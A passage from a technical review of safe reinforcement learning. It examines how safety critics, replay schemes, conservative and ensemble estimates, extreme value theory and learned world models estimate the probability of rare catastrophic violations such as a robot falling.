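The average outcome is the estimate that minimizes squared error. If the exponent is above 2, large errors count for more and the minimizing estimate moves toward the outliers.

For a state where the next step brings a cost of 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, setting the derivative of this loss to zero gives

V/(1 − V) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/(1 + α − αβ))

| True probability p | Estimate with α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | Estimate with α = 1, β = 0 |
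| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The critic overestimates small risks, which errs on the safe side, but it underestimates risks above one half, because escapes are then the surprising outcomes. TD learning also compounds the error. With α = 1 and no correction, the estimate for the robot's state 1 is 0.25⁴ = 0.0039, or 39 times the true value.

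The bias comes from selecting transitions by their outcome. If the agent replayed all transitions from state 4 more often, both falls and safe endings, the estimate there would stay at 0.1. Replaying dangerous states more often is therefore safer than replaying bad outcomes more often, although it requires knowing which states are dangerous.

Setting β to 1 removes the bias but restores the sampling error of the buffer. Like a Monte Carlo estimate, a fully corrected critic learns a risk of 0 if the buffer contains no violations, and too high a risk if violations are overrepresented in it.

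The weights can add further noise because the agent updates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition. If the error was tiny at the last replay but has grown since, the agent rarely picks the transition and gives it a large weight when it does. With up-to-date priorities, full correction can make training steadier than it is with uniform replay. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the updates vary least when the agent samples each transition in proportion to the size of its update and then makes all updates equally large. This method removes noise from the choice of batches, but not the error from having few violations in the buffer.

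"An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay" proposes a version of prioritized replay that drops the importance-sampling weights, changes the loss and gives every transition a priority of at least 1. This wouldn't help a critic that predicts probabilities. Its errors never exceed 1, so every transition would have the same priority and replay would be uniform.

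### Using the bias to make an agent cautious

Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, deliberately bias replay toward bad outcomes. Their agent uses tabular Q-learning and spends a share of its updates on replay. It replays actions more often if their rewards vary widely, and for each action it strongly favors the worst outcomes seen so far. They prove that learning still converges if the replay probabilities converge, but to the values of an environment where bad outcomes are more common than in the real one.

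In one of the two grid worlds, the short route to the goal includes moves that bring a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, or 20 on average. If half of the updates for one such move were replays of the bad outcome, the agent would learn from that outcome in 70% of the move's updates, and the average would drop to −40. Ordinary Q-learning took the short route, while the agent with biased replay took a detour. In the other grid world, which has a cliff and actions that sometimes fail, the agent with biased replay walked farther from the edge. Two older methods for cautious learning each succeeded in only one of the two grid worlds.

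The method is less suitable for rare violations. An action that has not yet caused a violation shows no extra variance, so it gets no extra replay. Even after a violation has occurred, a 0-or-1 cost with a probability of 0.0001 has only 1/2,400 of the variance of a cost with a probability of 0.4. The agent would use nearly all its replay on the common hazard unless the rare one had a much larger cost. The learned values also don't correspond to any stated level of risk, so a designer has to find a suitable v by trial and error.

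### Combining reward and cost errors

An agent with two critics has two TD errors for every transition, and a priority based on the reward error alone may ignore violations. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, combine them for a simulated car. Their cost is a calculated risk, based on the probability of a collision and the harm it would cause, and it stays close to zero apart from occasional spikes. The priority of a transition is

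p = ω_r|δ_r| + ω_c|δ_c|

where δ_r is the reward error and δ_c the cost error. With r as the ratio δ_r/δ_c, limited to between 0.2 and 5, the weights are ω_r = r/(1 + r) and ω_c = 1/(1 + r). The larger error therefore gets more weight. The cost error has a weight of 5/6 during a spike in risk and 1/6 when the reward error dominates.

Li and Okhrin trained the car on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes and tested it on 75 others. They also trained a version that differed only in using uniform replay, so this comparison isolates the effect of prioritization. The table shows the average risk to other road users, with the reported spread, when the cost included everyone's risk.

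| Cost limit | With prioritized replay | With uniform replay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.165 ± 0.135 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 ± 0.088 | 0.139 ± 0.121 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 ± 0.076 | 0.134 ± 0.112 |

Prioritized replay did better on average, but the spreads overlap heavily. When the cost included only the car's own risk, prioritized replay did better at two of the three limits and worse at the other. Li and Okhrin didn't compare their combined priority with the standard one, and they didn't measure whether the cost critic became more accurate. Their calculated risk also reflects near misses, so the result may not hold for a 0-or-1 cost.

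### A separate buffer for falls

A simpler approach is to store violations separately and decide in advance how many go into each batch. Schaul and colleagues mention an earlier method that did this with positive and negative rewards, and intrinsic fear did it with danger states. Ju and colleagues use separate buffers to train a critic for a simulated four-legged robot, partly to prevent forgetting. They draw 80% of each batch from the unsafe buffer and 20% from the safe one.

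The labels also increase the number of unsafe examples, because a state counts as unsafe if the robot falls within the next H steps. With H = 25, or half a second, one fall produces up to 25 unsafe examples instead of one. Examples further from the fall get less weight, by a factor of 0.95 per step, because it is less certain that the robot was already in danger. Other loss terms keep the critic's output consistent from one step to the next and less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. CVaR combines the outputs of five critics trained this way into one cautious estimate, and a safety filter adjusts the robot's actions when that estimate gets too low.

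Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with random pushes and noise in its actions. It completed more episodes than a robot with no filter or one with an older type of learned filter. They also compared their critic with a fall predictor modeled on SafeFall, a method for humanoid robots. On flat ground with pushes, their critic warned of a fall about 30 steps ahead, compared with 12 for the other predictor. It missed 8% of unsafe episodes, compared with 17% for the other predictor, but raised false alarms in 7% of safe episodes, compared with 2%.

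None of these comparisons isolates the effect of replay. The SafeFall predictor uses different labels, and the other experiments vary the horizon and the critic's inputs. No experiment removes the unsafe buffer or changes the 80% share. In the horizon experiment, 25 steps worked best and 50 tended to do worse, partly because the filter became too restrictive.

### Recovering the true probability

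Ju and colleagues interpret the critic's output as a probability and expect the unsafe buffer to help with calibration. The buffer may preserve the critic's ability to recognize danger, but as with intrinsic fear, a fixed share of unsafe samples makes the raw output much too high when falls are rare. The error is easy to correct in principle. Let π be the true share of unsafe samples and ρ their share in the training batches. In terms of odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p,

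true odds = output odds × π/(1 − π) × (1 − ρ)/ρ

If one sample in 1,000 is actually unsafe but unsafe samples make up half of each batch, the predicted odds that a sample is unsafe are 999 times too high. If unsafe samples make up 80% of each batch, the odds are 3,996 times too high, before allowing for the reduced weight of early examples.

| Classifier's output | True probability, batches 50% unsafe | True probability, batches 80% unsafe |
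| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.024 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

An agent that trained on evenly balanced batches and has a risk limit of 0.01 should therefore allow outputs of up to about 0.91. If it applied the limit to the raw output, it would block actions with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 and might never complete its task.

The correction doesn't change how the classifier ranks situations, so it is unnecessary when only the ranking matters. Schaul and colleagues tested prioritized sampling without the correction on images of handwritten digits. They removed 99% of the training images for five of the ten digits but left the test set balanced. Prioritized sampling made fewer test errors than uniform sampling, and came close to a method that multiplied the training errors on the rare digits by 100. But a classifier does well on a balanced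 test by treating the rare digits as common, which would make it overestimate the probability of a rare outcome.

The correction also assumes that the samples in each buffer are representative. An unsafe buffer that preserves old falls contains mistakes that the current policy no longer makes. The base rate π also drops as the agent improves, so a correction that was right early in training can be far too weak later. The agent has to estimate π from the violations it has seen. With ten violations, that estimate has a relative error of about 32%, which carries over to every small probability the critic outputs. Prioritized replay by TD error has no single correction factor, because the oversampling differs between transitions.

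### Ten crashes replayed a thousand times

Replay changes how much a critic learns from each violation, but it can't supply information about violations that never happened. If a robot works in 100 rooms and has crashed ten times, at least 90 rooms have no crash in the data. No sampling scheme can show which of those rooms are dangerous, even if the critic trains on each crash a thousand times.

Heavy replay can also lead a network to memorize its examples. Schaul and colleagues saw this risk in always replaying the transition with the largest error, which is partly why they made the choice of transition random. Horizon labels don't remove the risk, because the 25 states labeled before each fall are almost identical. Ten falls provide 250 unsafe examples, and a batch of 256 that is 80% unsafe draws 205 of them, so the network sees nearly the same falls in every batch. MICE's memory of unsafe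 states is also limited to past violations.

More information requires more violations, which researchers can cause under controlled conditions before training begins. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) did this in *Recovery RL* for simulated navigation and object handling, and for a surgical robot. For navigation, they placed the agent at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task where a robot arm had to pick up a block without toppling others, they guided the arm toward the block and added noise to its movements once it was close. This produced 20,000 transitions, 363 of which contained violations.

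These data train a safety critic like the one Srinivasan and colleagues introduced, along with a recovery policy that chooses actions with low estimated risk. A separate task policy pursues the reward, but the recovery policy takes over when the critic's risk estimate for the task policy's next action exceeds a threshold. Steering a robot toward obstacles changes which states it visits but not what happens after a given action, so it doesn't distort the local risk the way selecting bad outcomes does.

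Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and about 3 times as many on the surgical robot. Most of the other methods used a critic trained on the same violations, so this gain comes mainly from how Recovery RL uses the critic. In a separate experiment on the block task, removing pretraining on this data made performance much worse, while stopping the critic and recovery policy from learning during the task did much less harm. The method still worked well with 1,000 transitions, which would include about 18 violations at the original rate, but did worse with fewer.

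Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. In the block task, it was in control for at least 95% of violations, so the critic had usually detected the danger but the robot could not escape it. When a second arm moved through the workspace, the share dropped to 55% for one version of the method and 27% for another. It was 0% on the surgical robot, which had to avoid obstacles using camera images. The critic detected none of that robot's violations in time, although more than a tenth of its 6,000 pretraining transitions contained a violation.

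### Safe steps and safe episodes

Weighting single transitions can also fail when an agent uses the weights to learn a policy directly. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, studied agents that imitate a fixed dataset and give more weight to actions with a better safety value. On tasks with simulated running robots and a cost budget of 20, agents that used exact safety values still reached costs of 235 and 169.

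They prove that this can be unavoidable, using a corridor of T steps with a safe and a risky action at each one. Some episodes in the data are safe throughout, and the others mix the two actions at random. If p is the overall share of safe actions and the weights favor them by a factor W, the imitating agent acts safely at each step with probability

pW/(pW + 1 − p)

The agent has to act safely T times in a row. With p = 0.76 and W = 20, it acts safely on 98.4% of steps, but completes 100 steps without a risky action in only 21% of episodes. W would have to be about 3,000 for a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a risky action. If the agent instead imitates only episodes that were safe throughout, it needs just one such episode and never learns the risky action.

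The theorem is about imitation and does not cover critics. In the same corridor, a cost critic would learn that the risky action has a cost of 1, and an agent that blocked that action would be perfectly safe. If the agent instead treated the safety score as a mild preference, it would still run a small risk at every step.

Haroon and Fleming score whole episodes and imitate the best ones, using 200 labeled episodes to choose the cutoff. The procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the episodes are unsafe. When it can't certify a cutoff, it reports the failure and uses a conservative selection. The resulting agents met their budgets on 12 of 15 tasks. But only 9% to 52% of the episodes in the datasets Haroon and Fleming analyzed were safe, so there were many unsafe ones to filter out. If a robot falls once in 10,000 episodes, nearly every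 episode is already safe, and a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of containing no falls.

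## Conservative and pessimistic estimates

Many methods raise the critic's cost estimate to allow for what the data may be missing, rather than looking for more violations. Researchers call such an estimate conservative or pessimistic, but they also use these words for two other practices, which have much less effect when violations are rare.

### Three meanings of "conservative"

A method can raise an estimate because it has little data about a state or action. The added amount should shrink as data accumulate.

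A method can also give more weight to bad outcomes, for example by limiting the CVaR instead of the average cost. This expresses an attitude to risk, and it makes sense even if the critic's estimate of the cost distribution is exact.

A designer can leave a margin below the budget, for example by training the agent with a cost limit of 20 when the budget is 25. The margin is the same in every state, regardless of how much the critic has learned there.

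Suppose the four-state robot has completed 1,000 episodes without a fall, a run with a 90% chance of occurring, and its critic estimates a risk of 0. Lowering the risk budget by a margin doesn't help, because 0 is below every positive budget. Weighting bad outcomes more heavily doesn't help either, because the worst 5% of the recorded outcomes are also 0. Only an allowance for missing data can produce a positive estimate.

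With a 0-or-1 cost, limiting the CVaR also amounts to leaving a margin, because the CVaR is the failure rate divided by the chosen fraction of worst episodes. For the worst 5% of episodes, a CVaR limit of 0.002 is the same as a failure-rate limit of 0.0001.

### Raising estimates for actions the data lack

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, adapted a method from offline reinforcement learning that deliberately underestimates the reward of unfamiliar actions. They reversed its sign so that the critic overestimates the probability of failure. The critic minimizes

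α · (E_data[Q(s, a)] − E_policy[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

Both averages in the brackets use states from the replay buffer. The first uses the actions recorded there, and the second uses actions the current policy would take. The last term is the usual squared TD error, and α sets how strong the pessimism is.

For a critic with one table entry per state and action, setting the derivative to zero shows how much the first term adds. If π is the probability that the current policy takes the action and β is the action's share of the data for that state, then

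Q(s, a) = target + α(π/β − 1)

The cost estimate rises for actions that are more frequent under the policy than in the data, and falls for the others. Raising it for the more frequent actions is sensible because a policy tends to favor actions whose cost the critic has underestimated.

However, the added amount doesn't depend on how many violations the data contain. Suppose the robot sat down half the time in the data, but its current policy always walks. With α = 0.01, the formula adds 0.01 to the estimate for walking in every state. That is 100 times the true risk in state 1 but a tenth of the true risk in state 4. If all the data come from the current policy, π equals β and the formula adds nothing, so after 1,000 episodes of walking without a fall, the conservative estimate is still 0.

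The agent uses the critic both to train its policy and to check individual actions. Before each step it samples an action and accepts it only if Q(s, a) is at most

(1 − γ)(χ − recent failures per episode)

where χ is the permitted failure probability. If 100 attempts produce no acceptable action, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. With χ = 0.03, γ = 0.99 and no recent failures, the limit is 0.0003. A perfect critic would let the robot walk on in state 1 and stop it in the other three.

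Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. A point agent and a car had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or pushing it out of bounds, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They compared it with constrained policy optimization, an ensemble of critics, and unconstrained learning with and without a penalty for failures. Their method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods and earned similar or higher rewards. Constrained policy optimization and the ensemble also approached zero failures per episode, but much later in training.

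### What the bound on failures guarantees

The method comes with a bound that holds with high probability after every policy update:

failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage, and δ limits how far the policy may move in one update. ε_C is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The last term accounts for the new policy reaching states that the old one seldom visited, and the overestimate Δ must offset this term.

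The factor 1/(1 − γ)² makes this difficult. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, a common step size for such methods, the last term is 14 even if ε_C is only 0.01, although a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee a failure probability below χ, Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the worst-case value ε_C = 2. Δ would then have to exceed 28, but they cap the critic's estimates at 1, so this is impossible. The policy steps would have to be at least 200 times smaller for the guarantee to apply. The theorem correctly shows that small updates and overestimates in the right places make learning safer, but it doesn't guarantee a failure rate of 0.0001.

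A second theorem shows that if the permitted failure probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of transitions so far, the total number of failures grows at most in proportion to √t. This bound doubles when the number of transitions quadruples. The failure rate tends to zero, but the total number of failures can still grow without limit.

Failures still occurred in the experiments when the threshold χ was 0. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge "quite a few" and attribute them to the critic's large errors early in training. Average failures dropped quickly after about 500 episodes. They also point out that an agent learning online from a 0-or-1 failure signal has to fail a few times, because it has no other way to learn what a failure is. This is acceptable when a robot arm topples a block, but it rules out the method for catastrophes unless the failures can happen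 in a simulator or come from existing data.

### Several critics and their disagreement

Another common way to measure missing data is to train an ensemble of critics with different starting weights and often different samples of the data. Their estimates should be close together where they have plenty of data and further apart elsewhere. The pessimistic estimate is either the highest of these or μ + kσ, where μ is their mean, σ is their standard deviation, and k is a chosen multiple.

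Taking the highest estimate across critics counteracts the bias from minimizing noisy estimates. In the earlier example, two actions each had a true cost of 0.01, but the lower of their estimates averaged 0.0044. If each action instead gets the higher of two independent critics' estimates, the lower of the two actions' values averages 0.011, slightly above the true cost. With ten actions, the lowest value averages only about 0.003, so two critics aren't enough when there are many actions.

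*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses the higher of two cost critics' estimates for automated driving. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) use the highest of four estimates in an agent that adapts to a new task from its recent history, without changing its parameters. For each candidate action, they compare this estimate of future cost with the budget left in the episode. If the estimate exceeds the budget by x, they multiply the action's weight by e⁻ˣ, which makes the agent less likely to choose it.

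On five benchmarks, this raised the reward in four and matched or lowered the average cost in all five, compared with the same kind of agent without the check. The agent usually met its budget, and most of the exceptions were at budgets close to zero, which are the ones that matter for catastrophes. The formula is poorly suited to these budgets. If no budget is left and an action has a predicted 10% chance of a fall, the action still keeps 90% of its weight. Kwon and colleagues also tried blocking such actions outright, which gave similar results in most environments. They prefer the softer version because a hard threshold is sensitive to errors in the critic.

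### When all the critics agree on zero

Disagreement among the critics measures how much the estimate depends on the choice of training samples and starting weights. After 1,000 episodes without a fall, every sample of the data contains only zeros, so five critics trained on these samples will all estimate a risk close to 0 in state 1, where the data are plentiful. The average plus any multiple of the spread is then about 0, and so is the highest estimate.

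A bound based on counting behaves differently. By the rule of three, 1,000 episodes without a fall are compatible with a risk of up to 0.003, which is 30 times the true value. The same calculation works for the other states if the robot visits each about as often as expected:

| State | Expected visits in 1,000 episodes | True risk | Upper limit if no visit leads to a fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
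| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

The limits are far too high, but they rank the states correctly even though the data contain no falls. The ranking is correct only because the robot rarely enters dangerous states. A harmless corner of the room that the robot has visited once would also get a limit of 0.95. Counting visits is also impossible for a robot with continuous joint positions unless someone decides which states to treat as the same.

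Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, tested directly whether disagreement among critics reveals missing data. For 15 trained policies, they removed one region of the data and retrained five critics. As a control, they removed the same amount of data without targeting a region. They scored the critics by the chance that they disagree more on a state from the missing region than on one from outside it. Removing the region raised this score by 0.10 to 0.17. Most of the effect remained when they compared it with critics trained on noisier targets.

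Disagreement therefore responds to regions missing from the data, but the robot's data cover state 1 thoroughly and lack only a rare outcome there. Hou and colleagues warn that critics may agree because they share a bias, and that agreement doesn't prove an action is safe. All five of their critics learn from the same target, so an error in that target affects them all.

Their method adds a penalty based on a formula for pricing financial options, which equals a fixed multiple of the spread. In 175 training runs, they compared it with six other methods on five tasks where the cost occasionally spikes. On a task where a robot pushes a box, it had both the highest average return and the lowest average tail cost. On each of the other tasks, at least one other method beat it on one of the two measures. Removing the penalty had mixed effects, and on one walking task the penalty was active in only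 0.1% of updates, so the spread can't explain all of these results. Average cost is not enough to assess a policy, because in 18 of the 175 runs the final policy met the budget on average but exceeded it in the worst of its 20 test episodes.

### Critics that learn the whole distribution of costs

A quantile critic estimates several points of the cost distribution, such as the median and the 95th percentile, whereas an ordinary critic estimates only the average. This lets a method estimate CVaR or deliberately leave out the lowest costs.

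Li and colleagues pool the quantiles from several cost critics and drop a chosen number of the lowest ones. Averaging the rest gives a higher cost estimate, which counters the usual underestimate, and the designer can adjust the correction in small steps. On running tasks with a cost limit of 5 per episode, their agents quickly got close to zero cost in tests, while costs during training stayed near or below the limit.

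On the navigation tasks, where costs are sparse, they used an estimate of CVaR instead of dropping quantiles, because dropping them can stop the agent from learning. Quantiles can also miss very rare violations. With 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest is the cost that 98.4% of outcomes do not exceed. If the cost is either 0 or 1, this quantile is 0 whenever the probability of a violation is below 1.6%.

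Even a perfectly trained critic of this kind would therefore output only zeros in the robot's states 1, 2 and 3. In state 4, three of the 32 quantiles would be 1, for an average of 0.094, close to the true risk of 0.1. Dropping the lowest quantiles would raise the estimate in state 4 but leave the other states at zero. The critic would need more than 5,000 evenly spaced quantiles to give a nonzero estimate for a risk of 0.0001.

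Some methods avoid this by learning an average and a variance and assuming that costs follow a bell curve. Even if the average and variance are correct, this gives a CVaR of 0.021 for state 1, ten times the actual value of 0.002. For state 4 it gives 0.72, which is too low, because the worst 5% of episodes all end in a fall and the actual CVaR is 1. If the data contain no falls, the learned average and variance are both 0, and so is the CVaR.

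Estimating CVaR directly from sampled episodes avoids assuming a distribution of the wrong shape, but it uses only the worst few episodes. According to Hou and colleagues, the noise in the policy updates can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − α), where α is the confidence level. Going from the worst 5% to the worst 0.01% would multiply this factor by 500.

### Fitting a curve to the largest costs

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate the far end of a distribution from moderately large values. For many distributions, the amount x by which a value exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

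P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess. The shape ξ determines how quickly very large excesses become improbable. If ξ is negative, excesses have a largest possible value, and if ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, so very large excesses remain possible.

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) builds this into a critic by giving each state and action its own shape and scale. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) uses the fitted curve to estimate CVaR. In simulations that included hedging financial options, its method did better than averaging the largest observed costs, which can perform poorly when there are few large costs. However, the method has to vary each policy parameter separately to measure how the risk changes, so it works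 only for policies with few parameters.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to neural network policies. Their method, EVO, works as follows:

1. The agent collects episodes and calculates the average cost.
2. It fits a Pareto curve to the amounts by which episodes exceeded that average.
3. It requires the average cost plus a chosen quantile of the fitted curve to stay within the budget.
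4. It replays a transition more often if its reward or cost lies far out in the corresponding tail.

The curve therefore acts as a margin that widens as costs vary more. To have more examples of large costs, EVO also reuses episodes from earlier policies, multiplying each cost by the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the earlier one. This gives the correct average but distorts individual costs, and with them the shape of the tail.

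The experiments used navigation and running tasks with a cost budget of 25, ten million training steps and six random seeds. On the navigation tasks, EVO quickly brought its costs below the budget and kept them there, with rewards similar to those of constrained policy optimization. On the running tasks, it stayed within the budget throughout. Replacing the fitted curve with a fixed quantile also kept the agent within the budget, but its rewards were lower. EVO worked with as few as 10 samples for the fit on one task but needed more than 20 on another.

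A small sample can therefore be enough for choosing a margin near the budget, but not for estimating the risk of a catastrophe far beyond it. Suppose costs above 25 have a scale of 10. If ξ = 0, a cost above 25 has a 0.055% chance of also exceeding 100. If ξ = 0.2, the chance is 1%, or 18 times higher. With 20 samples, the standard error of ξ is about 0.25, so the data can't distinguish the two cases.

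### Binary costs and a different kind of accident

A 0-or-1 cost has no tail to fit, because every episode above the threshold exceeds it by the same amount, and an agent without violations has no such episodes. Gao, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem, where the fit may be poor because extreme costs are only slightly larger than normal ones. They suggest stretching the differences with a nonlinear transformation, but this can't help with a binary cost, which would still have at most two values.

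Extreme value theory becomes useful again if the designer replaces the binary cost with a graded one. A robot could record its smallest distance from the ledge in each episode, and a curve fitted to those distances would estimate how often the distance reaches zero. Extreme value forecasts for language models also rely on a graded score. The estimate is reliable only if falls are more extreme versions of near misses. If the robot keeps its distance from the ledge but falls when a joint breaks, the recorded distances contain no information about that risk.

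A curve fitted to ordinary costs can't reliably estimate the risk of accidents that differ in kind. For example, a robot might collect costs between 0 and 30 per episode by scraping walls, while once in 10,000 episodes its battery catches fire, at a cost of 10,000. A thousand episodes will usually contain only scrapes, and the fitted curve may describe them very accurately. But its estimate of the risk of a cost of 10,000 will be precise and wrong, because fires have a different cause. No choice of curve can fix this, and the CVaR of the observed costs has the same problem.

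### How pessimism prevents learning

Pessimism can permanently rule out safe actions. With the counting bound and a risk limit of 0.0005, the robot would need about 6,000 episodes without a fall before it could walk from state 1, but it can't collect them if it isn't allowed to walk from that state.

Pessimism slows learning in the experiments too. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that lowering the permitted failure probability reduced failures but made the agents improve more slowly at their tasks. They add that the method will fail without other help when the task is hard, for example when the robot struggles to stay upright. Their four-legged robot began with a controller that could already stand.

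Ju and colleagues found that a safety critic can be pessimistic about the wrong actions when a robot's surroundings differ from those in training. One version of their critic predicts the next state with a model of the robot's normal movements and estimates that state's safety. When the movements changed, disagreement within the ensemble spiked and its cautious estimate became too pessimistic, so the safety filter corrected actions unnecessarily. A model error in the other direction can leave an imminent fall undetected. A version that estimates safety from the state and action without the model was more robust.

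Too much pessimism can also make a critic less useful for training the policy. Training uses the slope of the estimated cost to determine which way to change an action. If the critic estimates the same high cost for every action, the slope is zero and doesn't indicate which change would make the action safer.

### Pessimism only where the critic is uncertain

In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) try to keep the slope informative by varying the pessimism. Their Uncertain Safety Critic gives each training sample an uncertainty score u, which measures how strongly the sample could still change the network's weights, given the other samples in the batch. Unusual samples score high. The strength of the pessimism is log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

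After each update, the method also picks the most uncertain samples and gives them artificial cost targets, which it interpolates from similar samples with confident predictions. The table compares the result with other critics on a task where a car has to press buttons, with a cost limit of 5. The last column gives the error in the slope of the cost estimates on a different task, where the car drives to a goal.

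| Method | Cost, buttons | Reward, buttons | Slope error, goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety critic | 9.50 | 6.20 | not applicable |
| Ordinary safety critic | 5.96 | 5.12 | 0.58 |
| Conservative safety critic | 5.57 | 5.48 | 1.95 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.01 | 6.38 | 0.10 |

Bethell and colleagues report that their method had about 40% fewer violations than an agent with no safety critic, but an ordinary safety critic achieves almost the same reduction. On this task, the new method improves on the ordinary critic by earning a higher reward at a similar cost. Its slope error was also 83% smaller than the ordinary critic's. The conservative critic's slope error was more than three times the ordinary critic's, which supports the concern about flat estimates. The new method had a lower cost than the conservative critic in five of the six tasks, but its average cost was still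 above the limit in four.

The artificial targets could be harmful when violations are rare. After 1,000 episodes without a fall, the robot has visited state 4 about once, so the critic is most uncertain there. Its confident predictions are all for safer states and are close to 0. Interpolating from them gives state 4 a target of 0, which makes the critic more confident without any new evidence that the state is safe.

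### Exploring for reward within a cost limit

Another approach keeps the cost estimates cautious but lets the agent explore optimistically. Li and colleagues do this by shifting the agent's exploratory actions toward higher estimated rewards. When the predicted cost is above the limit, the shift is not allowed to raise the cost or lower the reward. The agent takes the largest shift that keeps the predicted cost within the limit, up to a maximum that shrinks if recent costs have been too high.

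They tested this on three simulated driving tasks. Each collision, departure from the road or severe rule violation had a cost of 10. In the overtaking task, an agent using an earlier form of optimistic exploration collided in 97 of 2,000 test episodes and ran out of time in another 887. The new agent collided in 99 and never ran out of time. It also had about half as many collisions and road departures while collecting its training data (1,665 versus 3,215). Each method had only one training run, but the difference in timeouts is large.

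The method reduces the drawbacks of caution but doesn't improve the cost estimates, and Li and colleagues state that it relies on those estimates being accurate. If the critic estimates the robot's risk as 0, the predicted cost is within any limit, so the agent explores only for reward.

### Starting from a policy known to be safe

Theory offers a way out of the deadlock in which an agent can't collect the data it needs. It assumes that the agent begins with a baseline policy that already meets the budget. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an agent that combines optimistic reward estimates with pessimistic cost estimates. For each state, action and time step, the cost estimate is

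observed average + √(ln(HSAK/δ)/N) + U

Here N is the number of visits so far, H is the number of steps in an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, K is the number of episodes, and δ sets the probability that the bounds fail. The term U allows for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. The agent chooses the policy that looks most rewarding among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the budget.

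With high probability, every policy the agent uses will then have an expected cost within the budget. Some earlier guarantees limited only the total cost over all episodes, so cautious episodes could offset dangerous ones. Because the guarantee limits only expected cost, an agent that satisfies it can still have an accident.

Yu and colleagues measure the price of safety as regret, the total reward lost compared with always using the best safe policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is at most

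H^2.5 · S · √(AK) / (budget − baseline cost)

The loss per episode therefore shrinks as K grows, so the agent eventually learns. The bound improves on the previous best by a factor of √H. Its denominator is the agent's room for trying new things. If the budget is a failure probability of 0.0001, the denominator can't be larger than 0.0001, and dividing by it multiplies the bound by at least 10,000.

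The pessimistic term also shrinks slowly. With four steps, four states, two actions, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, it is 0.14 after 1,000 visits. Reducing it to 0.0001 would take more than two billion visits to each state and action at each step, even without U. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.0001 after 30,000 safe episodes, because it relies on the cost being 0 or 1 and on no violation having occurred.

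Offline methods can use the policy that produced the data as their baseline. Guo and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much the cost of their learned policy can exceed the cost of that baseline. The bound depends on how far apart the two policies are. For costs between 0 and 1, it is at least √(2ε)/(1 − γ)², where ε measures the distance. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is at least about 1,400, although the discounted cost can never exceed 100. It can guarantee an increase of at most 0.0001 only if the two policies are practically identical.

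Assuming a known safe baseline policy is often reasonable when the budget is 25 violations per episode, because a few hundred episodes are enough to check the policy. But Yu and colleagues assume that the agent knows the baseline's expected cost exactly. With a budget of one fall in 10,000 episodes, the agent would need 30,000 episodes without a fall just to confirm that the baseline is within the budget.

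## Rollouts in a learned model

A robot that has never fallen has still recorded thousands of ordinary movements. Model-based reinforcement learning uses such records to train a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent can practice in rollouts simulated by this model, where a fall does no damage. If the model has learned how the robot slips and where the ledge is, its rollouts can contain falls that have never happened. A world model has to learn event rates from the agent's own data, whereas importance sampling relied on simulators with known rates that a tester could change.

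### What a model adds to the same data

In 1,000 episodes, the four-state robot visits state 4 about once, so the data usually contain no slip from that state, which is the last slip before a fall. A model with a separate slip probability for each state then estimates this probability as 0, and none of its rollouts ends in a fall. Least-squares TD makes the same calculation from the same data, so this kind of model does not improve on it.

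A model becomes useful when it can generalize from common states to rare ones. Suppose it uses a single slip probability for every state. The 1,000 episodes contain about 1,111 visits and 111 slips, which give that probability with a relative error of about 9%. Raising the estimate to the fourth power gives the probability of a fall, with a relative error of about 36%. Monte Carlo would need about 77,000 episodes for the same precision, while the model needs only these 1,000, which usually contain no falls.

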